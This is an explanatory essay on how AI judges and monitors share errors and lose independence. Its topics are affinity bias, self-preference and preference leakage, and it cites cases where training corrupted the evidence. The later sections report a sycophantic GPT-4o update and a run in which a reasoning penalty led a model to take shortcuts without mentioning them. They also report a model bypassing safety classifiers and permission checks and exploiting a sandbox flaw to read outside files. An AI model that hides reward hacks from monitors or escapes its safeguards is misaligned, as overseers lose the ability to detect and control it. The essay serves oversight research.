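In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), which proposes another method of combining correlated votes, attributes the correlation partly to overlap between these collections. This overlap is a likely cause, since developers draw on much of the same public text, but none of the studies of judges above isolates it, because their judges differed in data, design, size and later training all at once. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors even when their makers and designs differ. Shared data could explain this, but accurate models may also miss the same questions because those questions are hard or their official answers are wrong.

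To isolate the cause, researchers would have to change only the pretraining data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, considered this too expensive. They instead took two pretrained models and trained each on the data that developers had used for the other's later training. They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision when someone rewords the options. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same later training.

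Other evidence comes from reward models, which developers use to score answers when training another model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model five times on text from one collection, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the sample of text it sees. They then made five reward models from each pretrained model. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those from the same run, and they worked better as a group. When a group chose the best of many summaries, its choice beat an ordinary summary 90% of the time if its members came from different runs and 87% of the time if they came from the same run. A single reward model's choice did so 85% of the time.

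So pretraining separately restores some independence even when the text comes from the same place, but it does not remove every shared error. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to score well with a group of separately pretrained reward models, about half its answers ended up containing lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Using a group did not prevent this because all the models rewarded lists. They had learned from the same text and the same preference data, so we can't tell from the experiment which was responsible.

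Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, kept the preference data the same and changed the pretrained model. When scoring one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and success, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and friendship. The pretrained models already had the same leanings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, regardless of their preference data. Two judges built on the same pretrained model can therefore inherit the same bias from it. But Llama and Gemma differ in more than their pretraining data, so these results do not show which part of pretraining matters.

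Experiments that do vary the data have mixed results. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems making decisions about people were more likely to fail the same individuals if the systems shared training data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared small models from separate pretraining runs. Their patterns of failing to refuse harmful requests correlated at 0.81 when the models shared pretraining data and 0.78 when they did not. If errors in judging follow the same pattern, choosing judges with different pretraining data would add little independence. But refusing a request is a different task from grading an answer, and datasets from different sources can still teach a model many of the same things.

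## AI judges that grade models similar to themselves

A judge can share mistakes with the model it grades as well as with other judges. Some public rankings of AI models try to avoid the resulting bias by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this is not enough, because judges also give higher marks to other models whose mistakes resemble their own.

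### A measure of similarity

Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues therefore measure only the agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. They call their measure chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

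A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The score approaches 1 as they come to agree on everything.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each gets 80 right. If they were independent, they would be expected to both be right on 64 questions and both be wrong on 4. CAPA's formula spreads wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options, so the models would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3 of those 4. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. Now suppose both models are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer to 8 of those 10. They agree on 78% of the questions, so CAPA is (0.78 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.37.

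If all their wrong answers had differed, CAPA would be 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, would give 0.375 in both cases, because it counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. CAPA can also use the probability each model gives to each option. If one model splits 51 to 49 between two options and the other splits 49 to 51, this method gives an observed agreement of about 50%, whereas comparing only their top answers would give 0%.

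The assumption about wrong answers can make CAPA too high. If every model that misses a question picks the same wrong option, chance agreement in the example rises to 68% and the score falls to 0.31. CAPA also treats all questions as equally hard, so two models could score above zero just because the same questions are hard for both, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software.

### Higher marks for similar models

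Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama got more of the multiple-choice questions right (51% against 41%). Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models both resemble a capable judge and deserve higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation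 ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to prefer applicants like themselves. A judge without an answer key could produce the same pattern without the favouritism the name implies, by making the same mistakes as the model it grades. The experiment also cannot show that similarity causes the higher marks, because that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

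### How a shared mistake becomes a pass

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistake, using answers from 71 models on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

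They then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge passes any answer that matches its own. If both models give the same wrong answer, the judge passes a mistake. If the judge is wrong and the other model is right, the judge fails a correct answer. The error in the final score is therefore

judge's score − true score = share of answers wrongly passed − share of answers wrongly failed

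Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 80 of 100 questions.

| Model being graded | Correct answers | Correct answers failed | Wrong answers passed | Judge's score | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, unrelated to judge | 60 | 5 | 9 | 64 | 4.1 |
| Weaker, related to judge | 60 | 5 | 12 | 67 | 3.1 |
| Stronger, unrelated to judge | 90 | 12 | 5 | 83 | 1.7 |

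The weaker models gain because they make many mistakes, some of which match the judge's. The stronger model loses because it correctly answers some questions that the judge gets wrong. A perfect model would score only 80 with this judge, while an exact copy of the judge would score 100. A pass is also weakest as evidence when the judge grades the stronger model, because the judge shares half of that model's few remaining mistakes. This is a concern for any company that uses an older model to check a newer one.

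The real judges on Helm showed the same pattern. Each one overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones.

It can be hard to tell which models are related. Two Llama models, one of which extends the other to handle images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the Helm questions that both missed. Text-unicorn, from Google, and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

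### Preference for a judge's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even where software could check whether an answer met each criterion. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the effect but did not remove it.

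Some apparent self-preference may be due to the difficulty of the questions. A model that could not answer a question may also be bad at judging other answers to it. To account for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that favours itself should choose its own wrong answer more often than the substitute.

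When they repeated four earlier studies with this comparison, the comparison accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half the results lost statistical significance. On reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B had chosen its own wrong answers 30% of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Some judges still favoured themselves. On a helpfulness test, Gemma-2-9B chose its own inferior answers 23 percentage points more often than the substitutes.

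This clears many judges of favouritism, but they still approve wrong answers to questions that they cannot answer themselves.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges favoured medical answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own answers. It measured this bias by comparing their rankings with those outside judges gave the same answers. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

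### Preference leakage

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger one. A judge related to the larger model can then favour the student's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this bias preference leakage in their paper *Preference Leakage*.

The researchers had three large "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two smaller "student" models on each teacher's answers, and the teachers judged the students against one another. The leakage score measures how much better students do when their own teacher is the judge. For example, two students would have a score of 24% if each won 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other student's teacher.

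Li and colleagues found a score of 24% for students of GPT-4o and Gemini when they trained one small model, and 28% when they trained another. They then used the first small model and varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data.

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
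| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series of the same family | 2.8% |

In the second row, the judge's preferences persisted when passed from one student to another. The score also rose in proportion to the share of training data from the related model, with no clear threshold below which the problem disappeared.

Unlike self-preference, preference leakage does not involve the judge's own answers, so leaving the judge out of a ranking does not prevent it. When Li and colleagues asked judges to recognise their students' work, the judges did no better than guessing. But a small classifier trained for the task could tell, 82% of the time, which of three students had written an answer, so the answers carried recognisable traits. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini from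 17.5% to 9%. Developers seldom disclose all their training data, so outsiders cannot easily rule out preference leakage.

The scores for students of GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero, which may mean there was no leakage. But the score only compares the two judges with each other. If GPT-4o and Llama reward the same style, each would favour the other's student as much as its own, and the score would still be close to zero.

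### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a large model learns from examples labeled by a small model. Researchers use this setup to study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The large model can end up more accurate than the small one.

Goel and colleagues paired four small supervisor models with three larger student models on 15 tasks. The supervisors had already trained on the tasks, so they averaged 79.2% accuracy, while the students started at 75.1%. The students finished at 82.5%. Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, so that difference explained much of the original relationship.

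A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as a student will repeat them in its labels, whereas a different one may correct some of them. To test this, Goel and colleagues also trained the larger student models on the correct answers and found the questions these versions still got wrong. Students trained by the supervisor answered 42% of these questions correctly when the supervisor had got them right, compared with about 12% when it had got them wrong. This is good evidence that students learned something new from their supervisors, though the experiment used only small models and tasks with two possible answers.

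### Do errors become more alike as models improve?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher among more accurate models. The trend appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and was steeper for models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different measure.

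Difficulty does not seem to explain the trend, since similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight rise on the hardest. But the trend depends partly on how similarity is measured. One alternative measure, which compares the probabilities that models give to each option without adjusting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

Both studies date from 2025, and later work has done little to test whether the trend continued. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an analysis of markets for expert services, assumes that shared errors make up a growing proportion of all errors as AI improves. It bases this assumption on the same two studies, so it does not corroborate them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 newer models but held capability constant to study other causes of shared mistakes. The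 strongest models also made few mistakes on several of its tests, which leaves little to compare, so a new study would need harder questions as well as newer models.

### Why models give the same wrong answer

If an answer key is wrong about a question, two models that answer it correctly will appear to share a mistake. This could create a false trend in which more accurate models seem to share a larger fraction of their mistakes. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong and every model answers those questions correctly. Those questions would make up 7.5% of the apparent mistakes for a model that scores 60% and 30% for a model that scores 90%.

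In the studies that examined faulty answer keys, the keys did not explain most of the overlap in models' mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. These small models made many real mistakes, so faulty keys could still matter more for the best models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found correlated mistakes even on carefully checked true-or-false statements.

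Models may also make the same mistakes because a wrong option is tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often encouraged by an attractive option. But a well-written trick question might mislead lawyers in the same way, in which case the models could agree without any special connection to one another.

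Tieman and Markou adjust for tempting options by checking how often other models choose them. This helps find pairs of models that are unusually alike, but it also discounts agreement that comes from false beliefs nearly all models share. Two models could therefore have a low adjusted similarity score and still miss the same dangerous fault. Overlapping training data may be one source of these shared beliefs.

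### From exam questions to safety judgments

A safety judge usually decides whether an action is acceptable rather than choosing among four or ten answers. If two judges both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must give the same wrong answer, so the 60% figure from Helm has no direct equivalent here. The relevant measure is how often both judges are wrong on the same case.

The multiple-choice format could also create some of the overlap. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. But most of that pattern came from one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain the agreement among hundreds of models.

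Models also make similar mistakes when they don't choose from a list of options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from other research. An event that surprises everyone will make forecasters err together even if they share no false beliefs, so a fair comparison would need people to answer the same questions.

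Judging an answer may be easier than producing one, especially when the judge can run code or look up facts, so the problem could be smaller for safety judges than these studies suggest. But Li and colleagues found more preference leakage on subjective questions, such as writing tasks, than on mathematics, and many safety judgments are also subjective. The exam results are a good reason to test safety judges for shared mistakes, but developers cannot use them to estimate how many to expect.

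### Choosing a less similar judge

Choosing a judge from another company may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. Their main comparison used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both probes still accepted 8.9% of false claims in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another kind of probe, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

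The formula for joint errors that Ghanem and Al-Bander use helps explain this. If the model and its judge each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of those claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving the judge's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.3%. A developer who chooses a less accurate judge for the sake of diversity may therefore make oversight worse.

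Using probes to read a model's internal activity also did not make the check more independent. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for how often each method answered "true", pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of ordinary answers. The probes did better because they were more accurate, but their errors overlapped at least as much as those of the ordinary answers.

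Using models with different designs may help more than using models from different companies, although the evidence is thin. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon models, one built as a transformer, the usual design for language models, and the other built on a design called Mamba. The transformer scored 0.16 to 0.17 on CAPA with similar models from Meta and Mistral, while the Mamba model scored only 0.06 to 0.07. Goel and colleagues concluded that a new design may not be enough to make models diverse, but these figures are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests.

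Tieman and Markou choose models by how differently they write. They measure the overlap between two models by compressing their answers to the same prompts together and calculating how much space this saves, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen for low overlap were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The method needs no answer key, but it removes only about one in ten wrong answers.

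Gorbett and colleagues found that the rate at which two probes accepted the same false claim ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, far more than the average difference between families. It is therefore better to test a judge on the mistakes of the model it will grade than to rely on who made each one.

### Calibrating each pair of judge and model

Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pair of judge and model against correct answers. One way is to have people label a sample of the model's work, then count how often the judge passes right answers (a) and wrong answers (b). The developer can then correct the judge's overall score:

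estimated accuracy = (judge's score − b) / (a − b)

For the weaker, unrelated model in the earlier table, the judge passes 55 of 60 right answers and 9 of 40 wrong ones. Correcting for these error rates changes the model's score from 64% to the true figure of 60%. If the developer applied the same rates to the model related to the judge, the estimate would be 64% instead of 60%, because the judge passes more of that model's mistakes. A new version of either model may also need a new sample.

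Li and colleagues tested several corrections with GPT-4 as the judge and human verdicts as the standard. Without correction, GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring its student models' answers was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting them. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6 points, and changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers did not help.

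Calibration corrects an average but does not identify which of the passed answers are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 65% on new kinds. Guessing would give 50%. Labels from one type of task may therefore be of little use for finding errors in another.

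Rare faults are especially hard to calibrate for. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of cases, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten examples. Even if the judge catches all ten, it could still miss up to a quarter of such faults. People may also mislabel the examples, particularly if they do not recognise the danger either.

A developer with no labels can find some shared mistakes by asking two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both claims, both have accepted a false one. Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted on three datasets, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. The mistakes it missed included cases where both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Those answers were consistent, so without labels they looked the same as correct ones.

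## Two cases in which training altered the evidence about a model

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning. Software or other models score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If a later check relies on something these scores (the training signal) have already rewarded or penalised, training can improve the check's result without improving the model. OpenAI and Google have each described a case in which this seems to have happened.

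### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but also fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

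OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, on 2 May, said that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

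Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and involve no users. They covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had discussed the risk. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

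OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers inside the company spent time talking to the model. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some worried about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The company then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results from the offline tests and the trial. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

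The testers' warning may look stronger in hindsight than it did at the time. OpenAI does not say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they have doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence. But the testers judged the model against the company's principles as well as their own taste, so they had a better chance of noticing a fault that users enjoyed.

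### Was user approval counted twice?

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped train the update, and they were also among the results OpenAI examined in the trial. Suppose, for illustration, that an update that serves users better wins a trial 90% of the time, and one that doesn't wins 30% of the time. A win then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a real improvement. If training has rewarded approval, so that an update that is only more flattering wins 80% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.1, even though the trial is the same and its users are just as honest.

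The two uses of approval differed in that the trial involved new conversations, so it could show whether the model pleased people outside its training data. OpenAI also looked at side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These might have added some evidence, but a person who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may also prefer it in a comparison and return to the chatbot more often.

OpenAI's account does not show how much approval was double-counted. It omits the weight of the new reward and the trial result that decided the release, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes. The company could have investigated this by training a second version without the new reward, then running both versions through the trial and a sycophancy test. If the new reward had made the model both more sycophantic and more popular in the trial, that would be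 good evidence of double counting.

Even without the new reward, the trial would have been a poor test for sycophancy, because people can enjoy flattery whatever caused it. The reward probably made the model more prone to the kind of flattery that the trial was already likely to miss.

User feedback still had some use. After the full release, OpenAI monitored usage and internal signals, including feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Many more people were using the model by then, and some may have described problems they could not express with a thumbs-down. OpenAI does not say which signals were decisive.

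### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality issues as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases over such problems based on testers' judgments or imperfect measurements, even when user trials looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

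The sycophancy tests and the greater weight on expert judgment address the dependence most directly, because neither has to rely on user approval to measure success. OpenAI also said it would revise its use of feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could improve the reward, but if the company also judged its trials by long-term satisfaction, it would again be training and approving the model on similar evidence.

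### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected this reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes.

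Despite the post's title, the run was a small one that was not part of Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. The source for this is a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it. In the second case, it still gets whatever reward the shortcut earns. A model can learn to do this without intending to hide anything, because training favours whichever answers score best.

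Over the course of the run, the frequency of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%. Features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have changed as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
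| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that counted words related to shortcuts would have reported a 61% improvement. A better monitor that recognised every open mention of a shortcut would have reported a 10% improvement, even though the model took more shortcuts and the number it did not mention quadrupled. If the better monitor never raised false alarms, the absence of a flag would have had a likelihood ratio of 8.9 in favour of an honest solution at the start of training, but only 2.7 at the end.

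The 61% figure measures a fall in words, not in shortcuts. If the number of openly discussed shortcuts had fallen by 61%, the total number of shortcuts would have fallen by about 45%, even with the larger silent share, and the model would have improved. The evidence that it did not improve comes from the solutions themselves.

In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, although the comparison covers only two runs. It does not show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to take more of them without a penalty. OpenAI had warned in March 2025 that penalising "bad thoughts" could teach a model to hide its intentions. Dragan and Popa present the Google run as an example of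 why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Similar errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Other developers have exposed reasoning to training signals by accident. Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that this had happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error affected two earlier models, as the AI safety research group Redwood Research points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning). Redwood also describes a separate, much smaller error in one of those two models, and a still earlier case that it attributes to unclear priorities.

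Exposing the reasoning does less harm if the scoring process ignores it. Redwood also acknowledges that Anthropic's claims about risk did not rely much on reading the reasoning. But the errors make it harder to interpret a lack of suspicious reasoning in these models.

OpenAI found a similar problem in 2026 when it built a system to scan its past training runs. In some runs, AI graders had seen the models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of training episodes. The company concluded that this had probably done little damage, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a test of how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning gave fairly constant results during the affected training.

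Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with this conclusion but finds that both results could miss the same kind of damage. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those episodes. Training might remove the mentions while barely changing the graders' average scores or the monitoring test. The reviewer put the chance at perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed mentions of dangerous goals or had a similarly worrying effect.

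OpenAI also found in experiments that more of this training did not noticeably change several properties of the reasoning. This is useful evidence about those properties, but a rare admission of a dangerous goal may disappear more quickly than an expression of doubt.

### Why blinding would not have helped

In most of the forensic cases, someone told an examiner or a witness too much, and a laboratory could still ask a second examiner to work blind. In these two AI cases, the problem arose without anyone telling the checkers anything, because training had changed the model's behaviour before the trial users rated it and, in Google's run, had changed the reasoning before any monitor could read it.

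Blinding monitors to earlier results cannot correct this, because even one from another company would read the same reasoning with the same omissions. Several such monitors might all report an improvement. Their agreement would correctly show that the reasoning mentioned fewer shortcuts, but not that the model took fewer.

The closest forensic parallel is a false confession that contains details the police let slip, because there too investigators altered the evidence before the court saw it. A recording of the interrogation can reveal that the police supplied the details, and saved versions of a model from different points in training can similarly show what changed. A developer can also check the model's reasoning against evidence that the penalty did not directly affect, such as the finished code.

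The damage to a monitor may also be limited. Redwood suspects that training on written reasoning mostly changes whether a model writes down thoughts it does not need for the task, and does less to help it solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning. If so, a monitor could still catch misconduct that takes a lot of planning, but could miss a simple shortcut or a bad goal that the model would otherwise have mentioned in passing.

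### Keeping some measures out of training

A held-out measure is one that developers use to check a model but not to train it. They hold it out because when people optimise for a measure, it stops being a good guide to what they wanted, a problem often called Goodhart's law. A monitor's reports on written reasoning or a sycophancy test can be a held-out measure, as long as it doesn't affect the rewards.

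This has a drawback, because a measure that finds a fault could also help to remove it. A developer that refuses to penalise shortcuts in the reasoning gives up one way of discouraging them. Google would probably have lost little by leaving the penalty out of its run, since shortcuts increased despite it. The choice is harder with a sycophancy test, because training on it might make the model less sycophantic but would also make a good score on that test weaker evidence that the training had worked.

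One answer is to train on some test cases and hold others back, but the two sets have to differ in more than wording. Redwood gives the example of honeypots, situations designed to test whether a model will misbehave when tempted. If a developer generates the training and test honeypots in the same way, the model may learn to recognise honeypots and behave well only in them.

Keeping a measure out of training also takes work. Redwood estimates that Anthropic would have needed a few hours to notice the error in the two earlier models, and about two person-weeks to build a fairly reliable way to prevent such errors. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the scoring process receives. If 8% of examples expose the reasoning, the sample will almost certainly include one. But the smaller Anthropic error affected fewer than one example in 10,000, so the sample would have less than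 a 1% chance of catching it. For such cases, Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in many examples and checking whether the score changes.

Hiding reasoning from graders does not fully protect it, because rewards for a model's final answers can still change how it reasons, and a model trained on an earlier model's writing can learn to leave out the same things. Redwood considers it very plausible that these effects matter more than OpenAI's small accident did. In Google's comparison run, hiding the reasoning was enough to keep mentions of shortcuts roughly constant, but other runs may differ.

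### How selection uses up a held-out measure

Developers can weaken a held-out measure without training on it. If a company revises and retests its model after each failure, then releases the first version that passes, it has used the measure to select the model. That version may have passed by luck or because its faults had become harder to see.

Suppose sound versions always pass a test and flawed ones pass one time in ten. Suppose also that either all of the company's versions have the same underlying flaw or none do, and that flawed versions pass or fail independently of one another. An outsider hears only that the released version passed.

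| Versions the company was willing to try | Chance that a flawed version passes | Likelihood ratio of the reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 |

The pass loses its value because the company would probably have found a version that passed even if all of them were flawed, not because the test became easier between the first version and the twentieth. Reporting the failures would restore much of the lost information. In this example, a single failure would reveal the flaw, since sound versions never fail.

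Selection is not always harmful, because a good measure will tend to pick out safer versions if there are any. Selection is also a much weaker pressure than training. Choosing one of eight versions gives at most as much information as three yes-or-no answers, whereas reinforcement learning can use scores for a vast number of responses. But the pressure accumulates as the company makes more choices. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its process included trials with users. Even if user ratings had never entered the reward, repeatedly choosing versions that users liked could have made the model gradually more agreeable.

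A company can slow this loss by writing new test cases and by saving one measure for the final decision. If the model fails that measure, the company has to act on the result, since releasing the model anyway would make the test pointless. But once the company changes the model and tries again, it is using that measure to select the model, so the next pass is weaker evidence.

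## The safety assessment of one frontier model, line by line

AI developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages and includes most of the kinds of checks discussed so far. Ten weeks later, Anthropic upgraded the models to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and the results for the newer pair show how one source of dependence has grown.

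Each pair of Fable and Mythos models is one model with two names, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for approved users.

### The lines of evidence

In the card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

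The broadest evidence comes from an automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through simulated scenarios and grades what it does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the audit as the company's most comprehensive alignment test, with thousands of scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on it than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5.

Anthropic also monitored the model's work inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. It seemed to do this to finish the user's task. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

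Red teams inside and outside the company attacked Mythos 5.1's safeguards, and researchers examined its internal activity. During testing, one outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research.

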